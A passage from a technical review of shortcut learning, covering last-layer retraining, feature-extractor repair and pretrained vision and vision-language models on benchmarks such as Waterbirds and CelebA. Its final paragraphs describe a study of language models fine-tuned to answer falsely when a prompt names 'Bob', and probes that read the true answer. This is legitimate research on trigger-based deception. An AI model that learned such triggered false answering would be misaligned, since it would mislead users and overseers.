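Partly balancing the groups can still help a lot. In a separate CelebA experiment, LaBonte and colleagues started from 92 people in each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. With 23 blond men left, worst-group accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 88.7% for equal groups and about 44% for standard training.

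### Selecting examples on which two models disagree

LaBonte and colleagues also proposed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which adjusts the existing last layer on a small set of useful examples. Its most successful version selects up to 500 held-out examples on which the fully trained network's predicted probabilities differ most from those of a copy saved earlier in training. It then obtains class labels for these examples and balances the classes during finetuning.

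The two-entry classifier with score c + 2s shows why disagreement can reveal minority examples. Suppose this is the full network and the earlier copy has score 2c + s. For a majority example of the positive class, c and s are both +1, so both models give a score of 3. For a minority example of that class, c is +1 and s is −1, so the full network gives −1 and the earlier copy gives 1. Shifting weight from one feature to the other changes the score only when the features point to different classes.

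LaBonte and colleagues prove this for models that share the same features and divide a fixed total weight between the core and shortcut features. Disagreement is larger for a minority example than for a majority example with features of the same strength, whichever model relies more on the shortcut. This is an advantage over methods that look for the early model's mistakes, which depend on that model relying more on the shortcut. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early model did better on that group.

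| Examples used by SELF | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Highest loss under the full network | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| Disagreement with an early copy | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Disagreement when some inputs to the last layer are randomly dropped | 92.3% | 85.7% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

SELF with an early copy comes within about three points of DFR on every dataset, using less than 3% of the held-out class labels. But choosing examples by disagreement explains only part of this result. On CelebA, random examples gave 80.2%, well above the 73.7% from class-balanced retraining on all the held-out data, although the random results varied a lot between runs. Blond men made up only about 2% of the examples chosen by disagreement, compared with 1% of the held-out set.

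SELF differs from class-balanced retraining in other ways that could explain the gain. It starts from the old last layer and uses far fewer examples, and LaBonte and colleagues chose its settings using group labels. Selection has a clearer effect on CivilComments. Choosing examples where the model disagreed with an early copy of itself raised the worst group's share of the selected examples from 7% to 24%, though random examples still did slightly better.

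### The "free lunch"

Class-balanced retraining seemed to help even when the held-out examples came from the training set and had the same imbalance. LaBonte and colleagues trained one network on the whole training set with balanced classes. They trained another on 95% of the set and retrained its last layer on the remaining 5%, balancing the classes in both stages. They used no group labels, even to choose settings.

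| Dataset | Whole network trained on all the data | Last layer retrained on a held-out 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 67.4% | 64.4% |

They called this a "free lunch" because worst-group accuracy rose by 8 points on CelebA and 20 on CivilComments without additional data or labels. They suggested that MultiNLI got worse because the network needed the held-out 5% of the training data, but they did not explain the gains on the other datasets. If retraining on held-out ordinary training data is enough, it must correct the shortcut in some way that does not depend on more balanced data.

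### Neural collapse, a failed explanation

Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, first looked for such a mechanism in neural collapse. Late in training, the representations of all training examples in a class can move towards the class average. Since most examples belong to majority groups, the average would mainly reflect those groups, and a last layer fitted to the collapsed representations could be biased towards the shortcut.

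Earlier work had found that new examples do not collapse in this way. Hill and colleagues therefore supposed that a last layer retrained on held-out examples could still learn from the differences between groups. Gradient descent would move the layer towards the maximum-margin solution, which under certain conditions has the best possible worst-group accuracy.

To test the first step, they compared the variation within classes with the variation between them:

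NC₁ = (1/K) tr(Σ_within Σ_between†)

K is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. NC₁ approaches zero as the classes collapse. On all four datasets, it fell early in training and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

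This is good evidence against collapse in the features they measured, but those may not be exactly the features the last layer receives. For ResNet-50 they used 100,352 numbers per picture (49 × 2,048), which suggests they measured the features before average pooling. The 2,048 numbers left after pooling could behave differently.

The second step of the explanation also failed. The retrained last layer had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data also did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations of at most 0.53 and close to zero on CivilComments.

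### Balance as the explanation

In the experiment already described, Hill and colleagues also tested whether better balance explained the gains. They used five ratios of minority to majority examples in each stage, and retraining tended to help only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. They compared retraining with whole networks trained on both parts of the data, so retraining had no advantage in the number of examples.

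At a given ratio, the retrained networks and the fully trained ones had similar worst-group accuracies, especially on CivilComments. Across the ratios, the average correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.99 on CivilComments, 0.93 on Waterbirds, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and about 0.75 on CelebA.

The correlations are based on only five ratios, and one of the CelebA correlations was just 0.35. The controlled change in balance is stronger evidence. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with a small vision transformer.

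They also retrained the last layer on the ordinary data without balancing groups or classes. On all four datasets, the result was worse than standard training or within one standard deviation of it, so holding out ordinary training data was not enough to improve performance.

The "free lunch" that LaBonte and colleagues reported came largely from a weak baseline. They had balanced the classes by sampling the rarer class more often, so each photo of a blond person in CelebA appears almost six times as often as each photo of someone who is not blond. When a whole network is trained this way on CelebA or CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy can fall sharply during training. Zhang (2025), in *Group Robustness Under the Microscope*, attributes this to overfitting the smallest group within the rarer class, whose few examples are repeated many times.

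Retraining the last layer can repair this damage. Hill and colleagues trained a whole network on CelebA with more weight on the rarer class in the loss, and its worst-group accuracy was very poor. Class-balanced retraining of the last layer raised that accuracy to within one standard deviation of that of their best single-stage network, trained on classes cut to equal size. The feature extractor did not change, so most of the damage must have been in the last layer.

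In three combinations of balancing methods, one on CelebA and two on CivilComments, the retrained network beat every fully trained network by at least one standard deviation. Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples used for retraining may have mattered, so balance may not explain every gain.

In all these experiments, the features were already usable, and the gain came from information about which examples the shortcut fails on. DFR gets this information from group labels, and AFR gets it from the network's errors. Class balancing helps to the extent that minority groups are concentrated in the rarer class.

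### Why equal groups are not always best

MultiNLI was the exception in Hill and colleagues' experiment. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that equal groups are not the best mixture for this dataset. Its method, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), learns a weight for each example instead of making the groups equal.

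GSR sets aside 10% of the training data for retraining the last layer and needs no group labels for it. A separate set with group labels serves as the target. The method fits a last layer to the weighted held-out examples, measures its loss on each target group and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss of the worst groups. It repeats this 50 to 100 times. To decide how to change the weight of example i, it estimates the effect of a small increase on the loss of a target group:

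change in target loss per unit of weight = −g_target · H⁻¹gᵢ

gᵢ and g_target are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the last layer's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. H⁻¹gᵢ gives the direction and size of the change in the fitted last layer, with the sign reversed. If the result is negative, the example should count more. For a whole ResNet-50 this calculation would be impractical, but a last layer has few enough weights to compute H directly.

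GSR matched DFR's worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and was about a point worse on CelebA. On MultiNLI it scored 78.5%, almost four points more than DFR and slightly more than group DRO, but its average accuracy was 79.8%, about two points below DFR's. GSR used the same group labels as DFR, so the MultiNLI result shows that the last layer can reach a higher worst-group accuracy on standard features than DFR achieved by retraining it on equal-sized groups.

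The groups received unequal total weights on all four datasets. Examples within the same group also received very different weights, so the gain on MultiNLI may come partly from choosing better examples and not only from a better mixture of groups.

### When errors are a poor guide

AFR assumes that when the network predicts an example badly, the shortcut probably points to the wrong class, but the example may instead have the wrong label. Suppose, in the earlier example with γ = 4, that another 5% of the held-out examples are majority examples with wrong labels, and that the network gives those wrong labels a probability of 0.05.

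| Type of example | Share of examples | p | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 90% | 0.95 | 21% |
| Minority, correct label | 5% | 0.1 | 35% |
| Majority, wrong label | 5% | 0.05 | 43% |

The labelling errors now have more influence than the minority examples, and they reduce the last layer's reliance on the core feature, the bird. A correctly labelled waterbird on land raises the weight on the bird and lowers the weight on the background. A waterbird on water labelled "landbird" lowers both. A mislabelled minority example does less harm because its background agrees with the wrong label, so the network predicts that label confidently and the example has little influence.

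The version of SELF that selects the highest-loss examples seems to run into this problem. On CivilComments and MultiNLI, LaBonte and colleagues found that the last layer classified under 1% of these examples correctly even after they had adjusted it on them. They suggest that high loss picks out the noisiest or most difficult examples, while disagreement picks out the most uncertain ones. On CivilComments, the high-loss version scored 62.7%, far below the 80.5% from random examples, even though half the examples it selected came from the worst group. But it did better than the disagreement version on MultiNLI, so examples that the last layer cannot fit are not always harmful.

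Qiao and colleagues tested GSR, which weights held-out examples by their effect on a trusted target set instead of by their loss. They gave up to 40% of the held-out examples the wrong class label but kept the target set clean. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, and on Waterbirds nearly all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. This protection depends on group labels for the target set, whereas AFR uses group labels only to choose its settings.

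All these methods also need some minority examples in the retraining data, because without them no choice of weights can distinguish the core feature from the shortcut.

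## Repairing the feature extractor when the last layer is not enough

Changing the feature extractor takes much more work than refitting the last layer, so it helps to find out first which one is causing the errors. You can usually tell by comparing three worst-group accuracies: the model's own accuracy, its decoded accuracy, and the accuracy of a reference network trained on data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Two invented networks show how to interpret these accuracies.

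| | Model | Decoded | Reference | Points lost in the last layer | Points lost in the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 40% | 91% | 94% | 51 | 3 |
| Network B | 40% | 60% | 94% | 20 | 34 |

Both networks look equally bad in use. A new last layer would repair almost all of A's loss but leave B 34 points short.

Real cases fall in between. On Waterbirds, the three figures from Kirichenko and colleagues were about 75%, 93% and 92%, so the extractor had no measurable loss. In Qiu, Kuang and Goel's cat-and-dog version of Dominoes, the accuracies on balanced data were about 69%, 78% and 85%, so the last layer accounts for about nine of the 16 missing points and the extractor for the other seven.

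Comparing the model with the reference network shows whether a feature is suppressed or too hard to learn. If the reference also scores 60%, removing the shortcut would not help, and more data or better pretraining is more likely to. The comparison is fair only if the reference has the same architecture and starting weights as the model and trains on about as many examples.

Refitting the last layer on too little data can make a feature extractor look worse than it is. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, refitted last layers on MultiCelebA, a version of CelebA with more than one shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 73.9% with a fifth of the group-balanced data and 76.4% with all of it. The extractor was the same in both cases, so the 2.5-point difference came from the amount of data used for refitting.

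Small test groups are another source of error. The CelebA test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 88% on that group is uncertain by about five points in either direction. A three-point gap between decoded and reference accuracy, like network A's, could easily be due to chance.

### Reading earlier layers

If the last layer's representation has lost the core feature, an earlier layer may still have it. In that case, the repair that takes the least compute is to keep the extractor's weights fixed and train the new classifier on the outputs of earlier layers as well as the last.

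Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, extended deep feature reweighting (DFR) to all layers. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the standard way.
2. Join the outputs of all its layers into one long list of features, and fit a linear classifier to this list on group-balanced held-out data.
3. Keep only the small share of features with the largest weights.
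4. Fit a new linear classifier to those features, again on group-balanced data.

The second step needs a penalty that removes whole features, because the list is far longer than the usual 2,048 entries. Hameed and colleagues used the group lasso, which adds

λ Σⱼ √(Σₖ wⱼₖ²)

to the loss, where wⱼₖ is the weight from feature j to class k. The square root ties together all the weights of one feature, so they tend to reach zero together. The same quantity, √(Σₖ wⱼₖ²), then serves as the feature's score in the third step.

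| Dataset | DFR, worst group | All-layer reweighting, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% ± 0.7 | 88.6% ± 0.5 |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% ± 0.4 | 90.9% ± 0.5 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.8 |

These are averages over five runs. The gain on the skin lesions is smaller than the spread between runs, and on Waterbirds the method does worse than DFR. The CelebA gain is larger than the spread, but the DFR baseline is weak. Kirichenko and colleagues got 88.3% with ordinary DFR, and Uselis and Oh got 88.6%, the same as all-layer reweighting. Hameed and colleagues also trained the underlying CelebA network for 20 passes through the data for their own method but 6 for DFR, so the extra layers may not have caused the gain.

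For HAM10000, most of the selected features came from the later layers. When they selected features on unbalanced data instead, more came from the early layers, which they attribute to strong shortcut features in those layers.

Uselis and Oh fit a separate linear classifier to each layer before the last representation. They keep the classifier with the best validation accuracy and discard the layers above the one it uses.

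| Dataset | DFR, worst group | Best earlier layer, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% ± 0.5 | 93.0% ± 0.4 |
| CelebA | 88.6% ± 0.4 | 89.7% ± 0.6 |
| MultiCelebA | 76.4% ± 0.2 | 79.6% ± 0.2 |

The result on MultiCelebA is the clearest, since the gain is many times the spread. With a fifth of the group-balanced data, the earlier layer reached 79.0%, more than DFR reached with all of that data. In a separate experiment, the gain on MultiCelebA was 6.3 points, but Uselis and Oh chose the layer by its test accuracy, which favours the method with more layers to choose from.

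Earlier layers help much more when no balanced data are available for fitting. Uselis and Oh refitted classifiers on the original, unbalanced training set and used held-out data only to choose the layer and settings. Using an earlier layer's representation instead of the last layer's raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 82.0% on CelebA and from 79.4% to 87.1% on Waterbirds.

This gain is a poor measure of how much core information the last representation has lost. On Waterbirds, classifiers fitted to balanced held-out data scored 93.9% on the last representation and 94.0% on the layer before it, so both contained what the classifier needed. They differed in how they represented the minority examples that the network had trained on. Uselis and Oh compared the average distance between a group's training and test examples with the average distance among its training examples. On CelebA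 and MultiCelebA, the gap between these two distances was largest for minority groups in the last representation, and much smaller in earlier layers. A classifier fitted to an earlier layer therefore transfers better from the minority examples used in training to new ones.

### Replacing average pooling

In a convolutional network, the last representation loses information through average pooling. The final convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features at each of 49 positions in the image, and pooling replaces the 49 values of each feature with their mean.

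Suppose a neuron responds to both birds and water, with value c at the bird's position and s at the background's. Average pooling gives (c + s)/2. If every neuron mixes c and s in the same proportion, no last layer can separate them. A weighted sum over positions, with weight 1 for the bird and 0 for the background, would give c. The weights have to depend on the picture because the bird's position varies.

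*Deep Attention Reweighting* puts this into practice in three steps:

1. Train the network in the standard way.
2. Replace average pooling with an attention module, which computes a weight for each position.
3. Freeze everything below the module, and train the module and the last layer on group-balanced data.

The module holds several learned vectors, called queries, and compares each with the features at every position. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1. The first round of attention adapts the queries to the image, and the second uses the adapted queries to collect the features for the last layer.

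Experiments on stacked digits and photographs support the explanation. The researchers replaced one half of a picture at a time and measured how much each neuron's output changed. The two halves had about equal influence on a feature map as a whole, but individual positions in the map responded almost entirely to one half or the other. Pooling therefore mixes signals that were still separate in space.

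They made the same measurement on the final scores. The photograph, which is the core half, accounted for 69.9% of the change after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.2% with the attention module. In a network trained with no correlation between digit and label, it accounted for 95.6%.

| Dataset | DFR | *Deep Attention Reweighting* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, ten classes | 75.6% ± 0.8 | 79.0% ± 0.4 | 3.4 |
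| Spawrious (generated pictures of dogs) | 94.6% ± 1.4 | 98.6% ± 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Waterbirds | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 74.6% ± 0.7 | 1.3 |
| SpuCo Animals | 63.2% ± 1.0 | 67.1% ± 1.7 | 3.9 |
| CelebA | 96.2% ± 1.3 | 97.4% ± 0.5 | 1.2 |
| UrbanCars | 87.1% ± 0.5 | 89.7% ± 1.0 | 2.6 |

These figures are averages over all minority examples, not worst-group accuracies. The networks started from random weights and used a new split of Waterbirds, which is why the Waterbirds accuracies are so much lower than elsewhere. The gain on CelebA is within the spread of the three runs. Group DRO beat both methods on Waterbirds, with 76.7%.

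Retraining the final convolutional layer along with the last layer involves more weights than the attention module, but it improved on DFR only modestly, so extra capacity alone does not explain the attention module's gains. Attention did no better than DFR on coloured digits, where the core feature and the shortcut occupy the same pixels, because weighting positions cannot separate them.

### Protecting features during training

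Attention and earlier layers can only use what the network has kept. Other methods intervene before training damages the features.

Freeze then Train, which Ye and colleagues designed for cases where the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, protects some features from the labels altogether. It starts from a pretrained extractor and works as follows:

1. Compute the representation of every training picture, find its main directions of variation with principal component analysis, and freeze the features along these directions.
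2. Make a second copy of the pretrained extractor and train it with the labels in the standard way, together with a last layer that reads both the frozen and the trainable features.
3. Refit the last layer on group-balanced data.

The first step uses no labels, so misleading labels cannot cause it to discard a useful feature. By default, the method freezes a quarter of the features, or 512 of the 2,048 in a ResNet-50. Ye and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, the test loss approaches the best possible value as long as enough features are frozen, whichever feature is noisier.

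They tested this in their flipped-label experiments on Waterbirds. Every method got a new last layer at the end, so the standard-training column is close to DFR. The last column gives the results when all the features come from the frozen part.

| Core noise | Standard training | Freeze then Train | Frozen features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 4% | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.6% |
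| 6% | 90.8% | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.6% | 92.4% | 93.1% |

On Waterbirds, Freeze then Train gained almost five points when 10% of the labels were wrong and lost half a point when the labels were clean. But the frozen features alone did slightly better at 6% and 10% noise, so Waterbirds is a poor test of whether the trained part adds anything. On Dominoes, which is more informative, Freeze then Train beat standard training by 4.1 points on average across 25 combinations of noise, and by 9 at most. On CelebA the average gain was only 0.3 points.

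The method also helped on three image datasets where the network trains on some styles of picture and the last layer is refitted on another. Average accuracy rose from 91.7% to 94.1% on PACS, from 76.6% to 79.4% on Office-Home and from 83.3% to 85.6% on VLCS. The finished model contains two extractors, but each training pass takes no longer because only one of them changes. If the starting weights were random, principal component analysis would find nothing worth freezing.

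A milder way to protect features is to let them all change, but by less. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, recommend fitting the last layer first, with the extractor frozen, and then training the whole network. They attribute the damage from ordinary fine-tuning to starting with a random or zero last layer, which forces the extractor to change while the last layer is still learning.

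In a small example, the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has made this sum the network's only feature. All the training examples have x₂ = 0. If the last layer's weight starts at zero and gradient descent trains the whole network, that weight rises to 0.79 and the feature becomes 1.27x₁ + x₂. The network now fits the training examples, since 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1. But when x₁ = 0, the output is 0.79x₂, about 21% too small. If the last layer is fitted first, its weight becomes 1 and the training error is zero, so the feature never changes.

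Kumar and colleagues compared the approaches on ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as paintings for a network trained on sketches.

| Method | Average accuracy, ordinary test data | Average accuracy, changed test data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Fitting the last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

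On one of the datasets, Kumar and colleagues measured how far the representations moved during training. Ordinary fine-tuning moved them about 20 times as far as the two-step method did. Even when they used the changed test data to choose the best point to stop fine-tuning early, it averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for fitting only the last layer.

The advantage depends on good pretrained features. With a weaker pretrained network, ordinary fine-tuning beat last-layer fitting on changed data by 71% to 66%.

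None of the ten datasets is a standard shortcut benchmark, and the study has no comparison with DFR. In Waterbirds, a last layer fitted to the ordinary training data would rely on the background, so the second step would start from a biased classifier. Fitting the last layer to group-balanced data would avoid that, but later training on unbalanced data could bring the bias back.

### Building a larger set of features

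Protection cannot help if pretraining never produced the core feature. The network then has to learn a feature that standard training gave it too little incentive to learn.

In 2022, Jianyu Zhang, David Lopez-Paz and Léon Bottou proposed a method for repairing the extractor, called rich feature construction. It trains a first network, then divides the training examples into those the network gets right and those it gets wrong. A second network must do well on both sets, so it cannot repeat the first one's solution. After a few rounds, a single new network learns to reproduce the answers of all the earlier ones, which forces its extractor to hold all their features.

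On Waterbirds, the first network's errors would ideally be the minority examples, and the second round would then resemble group DRO with guessed groups. Like other methods that rely on a network's errors, this method fails if the first network has memorised its training examples or if the shortcut always matches the label.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* proposes feature-augmented training, which does something similar within one network. In each round, the network learns from the examples it currently gets wrong. The last layers from earlier rounds must also keep working on the examples they got right, which stops the extractor from losing old features as it learns new ones.

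In 2023, Zhang and Bottou took a simpler approach, training several networks on the same data with different random starting weights, joining their representations end to end and fitting one last layer to the result. The separate networks were about equally accurate, and joining them added little on the original task. But on new tasks and changed data, the joined representation did substantially better than a single network of the same total size. The networks must therefore have learned different features, even though each network's features were enough for training.

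This suggests that networks miss some features by chance, and that joining four networks can recover those. Joining would help less with a feature that every training run suppresses, as may happen to texture in Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature pictures. It also lengthens the representation, to 8,192 entries for four ResNet-50s, while the number of balanced pictures available for fitting the new last layer stays the same.

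### Choosing which layers to retrain

With some labelled data from the new conditions, one can also retrain part of the extractor. Retraining one block of layers from its existing weights is much less risky than retraining the whole extractor from random weights on a few hundred pictures, which destroys useful features.

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022), Lee, Chen and colleagues trained one block of a network at a time on a small set of new examples and froze the rest. In all their supervised comparisons, training the best single block worked better than fine-tuning the whole network, but which block was best depended on how the data had changed.

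| What changed | Example | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The appearance of the whole picture | Blur or noise | First block |
| The kinds of object within a class | Different vegetables | A middle block |
| The relation between features and label | Waterbirds, CelebA | Last layer |

Lee and colleagues explain this with a two-layer network. If a known transformation distorts every input, changing the first layer can undo the distortion, and the later weights remain correct. If the inputs stay the same but the labels follow a different rule, the features remain correct and the last layer must change. Waterbirds with unrelated backgrounds is an example of the second case, which is why DFR does so well there.

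The choice of layers also matters on two datasets with less tidy changes. Camelyon17 contains tissue pictures from several hospitals, whose equipment and lighting differ. When Lee and colleagues adapted a pretrained vision transformer to a new hospital, retraining only the first layer raised accuracy from 86.2% to 95.6%, while retraining only the last layer raised it to 90.1%. On satellite pictures from new regions, retraining the last three blocks raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.9%, while retraining only the last layer raised it to 36.9%. The satellite results varied by several points between runs.

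A hospital's equipment can thus cause two problems. If the network uses a scanner's mark as a cue for disease, the last layer gives the mark too much weight. If a new scanner changes how the whole image looks, the early layers may no longer produce the right features, and refitting the last layer cannot fully correct this. Lee and colleagues also tried selecting layers automatically by the size of their gradients, which beat full fine-tuning but did not beat choosing the layers by hand.

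### Gains over deep feature reweighting

Most of these methods need no more labels than DFR. Their costs differ more than their measured gains.

| Method | Data needed | Extra computation | Gain over DFR or a refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier layer (Uselis and Oh) | Same as DFR | A linear classifier for each layer | 0.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.1 on CelebA, 3.2 on MultiCelebA |
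| All-layer reweighting (Hameed and colleagues) | Same as DFR | A large linear classifier to select features | −1.9 on Waterbirds, 2.6 on CelebA, 2.4 on HAM10000 |
| *Deep Attention Reweighting* | Same as DFR | Training a small attention module | 1.2 to 4.0 on six datasets |
| Freeze then Train (Ye and colleagues) | Same as DFR, plus a pretrained network | A second extractor in the finished model | On Waterbirds, −0.5 with clean labels and 4.8 with 10% noise |
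| Last layer first, then all (Kumar and colleagues) | Ordinary training data | About the same as fine-tuning | No direct comparison |
| Rich or joined features | Ordinary training data, plus DFR's for the last layer | Several complete training runs | No established gain on Waterbirds or CelebA |
| Retraining one block (Lee and colleagues) | Labelled examples from the new conditions | Less than full fine-tuning | None on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the last layer is best |

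Several of these gains are too small to trust. The 0.1 points on Waterbirds, the 2.4 on HAM10000 and the 1.2 from attention on CelebA are within the spread between runs. The 1.1 points from an earlier layer on CelebA exceed the spread, but if blond men are the worst group, the gain amounts to two of that group's 180 test pictures. Training again does not remove this uncertainty, because every run is tested on the same 180 pictures.

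Waterbirds also leaves almost no room for improvement. The gains are clearer on datasets where the feature extractor needs more repair. These are MultiCelebA and UrbanCars, which have several shortcuts at once, and Dominoes, Spawrious and SpuCo Animals, for which the networks started from random weights.

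## Whether the results hold for large pretrained models and language models

Most of the image networks in these experiments were ResNet-50s pretrained on about a million labelled photographs, a small dataset by current standards. Izmailov and colleagues tested whether larger and better-pretrained networks behave the same way by training 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 each on the satellite photographs and chest X-rays. The models differed in size, architecture and pretraining.

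### Scale and pretraining

On every dataset except the X-rays, decoded accuracy rose nearly linearly with average accuracy. Worst-group accuracy before refitting was less predictable. Many of the Waterbirds models scored about 20% on their worst group, whatever their average accuracy. On CelebA, the highest worst-group accuracy before refitting was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with 95.45% average accuracy. ConvNeXt XLarge, a much larger convolutional network, had a higher average accuracy (96.2%) but a lower worst-group accuracy. Models with higher average accuracy therefore had better features, but their original last layers did not reliably make better use of them.

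This relationship partly follows from how it is measured. A classifier that uses only the background cannot exceed 95% average accuracy on Waterbirds, so any model that does must be using the bird. The larger models also tended to have more pretraining, so the effects of size and pretraining are hard to separate.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, new last layer | ConvNeXt, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.1% | 97.2% (Large) |
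| CelebA | 89.4% | 92.2% (Large) |
| FMOW | 41.6% | 50.6% (Small) |

These are worst-group accuracies after standard training and last-layer retraining. Architecture seems to matter less than pretraining. Ghosal and others reported 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, without refitting, for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. ConvNeXt Large, which is not a transformer, reached 88.9% with similar pretraining.

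The 97.2% on Waterbirds says little about what a large network learns when a shortcut is available. A ConvNeXt Large pretrained only on ImageNet-22k had a decoded accuracy of 94.0% before it had seen any Waterbirds training pictures, and 94.3% afterwards. Many of the bird species in Waterbirds are categories in ImageNet-22k, so the network had already learned to recognise them from labelled examples. (The 97.2% model had an extra stage of pretraining on the standard ImageNet.)

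CelebA is becoming a weaker test for the same reason. Training on it added 15 points for a ResNet-50, but ConvNeXt XLarge reached 88.3% without that training, only about four points below the best model trained on CelebA. For many models, training on CelebA also made gender harder to read from the representation, even though gender helped predict the label.

Whether a model was pretrained mattered more than how it was pretrained. With a ResNet-50, pretraining on ImageNet labels gave the best features, but contrastive pretraining without labels came close. Contrastive learning can suppress features in artificial images, but it evidently learned most of the features needed for these tasks from ordinary photographs.

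### Vision-language models

CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 learn from captioned images, and many people use them as ready-made feature extractors. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested both on Waterbirds, with the usual 95% match between bird and background and with a perfect match. They also developed background-invariant anchor pre-training (BAP), a method for making the representation less dependent on the background.

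| Method | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer fitted to the training data | 61.6% | 24.5% | 67.4% | 21.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 91.3% | – | 92.2% | – |
| Extra training on the same pictures as BAP, with class labels | 82.7% | 71.4% | 88.3% | 76.8% |
| BAP, then a last layer fitted to the training data | 92.1% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |

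The first two rows show the same pattern as ResNet-50, with deep feature reweighting raising worst-group accuracy by 25 to 30 points. Pretraining on a huge collection of captioned pictures produced features from which the birds could be identified, but a new classifier still used the shortcut.

BAP depends on the object and the background making roughly additive contributions to the representation. To measure this, Zaazou and Thomas took the representations of an object alone (v_a), a background alone (v_b) and the two combined (v_ab), scaled each to length 1, and calculated

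S = cos(v_ab, v_a + v_b)

A score of 1 means the combined picture's representation points in exactly the same direction as the sum. Across 300,000 combinations, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2 and 0.82 for CLIP, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels and 0.66 for DINOv2.

These scores may overstate how additive the representations are. Zaazou and Thomas note that the representations of natural pictures occupy a narrow cone, so even unrelated pictures have similar representations. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.8, S would be 0.84 even if a combined picture had no special relation to its parts.

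BAP uses the additive structure in two stages:

1. Cut an object out of its picture and paste it onto many random backgrounds. Average the representations that the original model gives these pictures, and scale the average to length 1. This is the object's anchor.
2. Paste the object onto new backgrounds and train the model to bring each picture's representation close to the anchor.

If each representation is roughly an object part plus a background part, averaging over K backgrounds keeps the object part and replaces the background part with the mean of all backgrounds. That mean is the same for every object, so it carries no information about the class. The remaining background noise has variance proportional to 1/K.

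The anchors also preserve information the model has already learned about objects. When Zaazou and Thomas replaced them with two random directions, one for each class, worst-group accuracy was still 90.2% on artificial pictures but fell to 11.7% on real ones.

The 91.8% and 92.7% at a perfect match are consistent with the rule that a network needs some counterexamples to learn which feature is core. BAP had already provided counterexamples, without needing class labels, by showing the model birds on random backgrounds, using the same collections of birds and places from which Waterbirds was made. BAP made better use of these pictures than extra classification training did, by 16 to 20 points at a perfect match.

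BAP also transfers beyond Waterbirds. It raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points over the original models on real photographs of birds in unusual surroundings. It added 30 points for CLIP on cars and trucks, although none of the pasted objects were trucks. It worked nearly as well with 50 cut-out objects as with about 5,000, provided each appeared on enough backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy at a perfect match fell from 91.6% to 82.5% with rectangular cut-outs, which include some of the original background.

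BAP needs no background labels, unlike the linear autoencoder used earlier to separate birds from backgrounds, but it requires cut-out objects and retraining of the feature extractor. It cannot help with CelebA, where the shortcut is part of the person and cannot be cut away. It also makes the model worse at recognising backgrounds, which matters if a later task is to identify the place.

### Answers that a language model does not give

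A language model's last layer scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model uses this layer for everything it writes, so refitting it to improve one kind of answer could disrupt others. Researchers therefore usually leave the model unchanged and fit a probe to one of its middle layers.

A successful probe means something different for a language model than for an image classifier. The probe can become an image classifier's new last layer, but in a language model it is a separate classifier and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Last-layer retraining works as it does for images only when a language model has been turned into a classifier, as with BERT on MultiNLI.

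Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether the right answer can still be read from a model that has learned to give a wrong one. They fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. The training answer was correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob". For pairs of sentences, the false rule was to answer "contradict" whenever the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never", which is the shortcut in MultiNLI.

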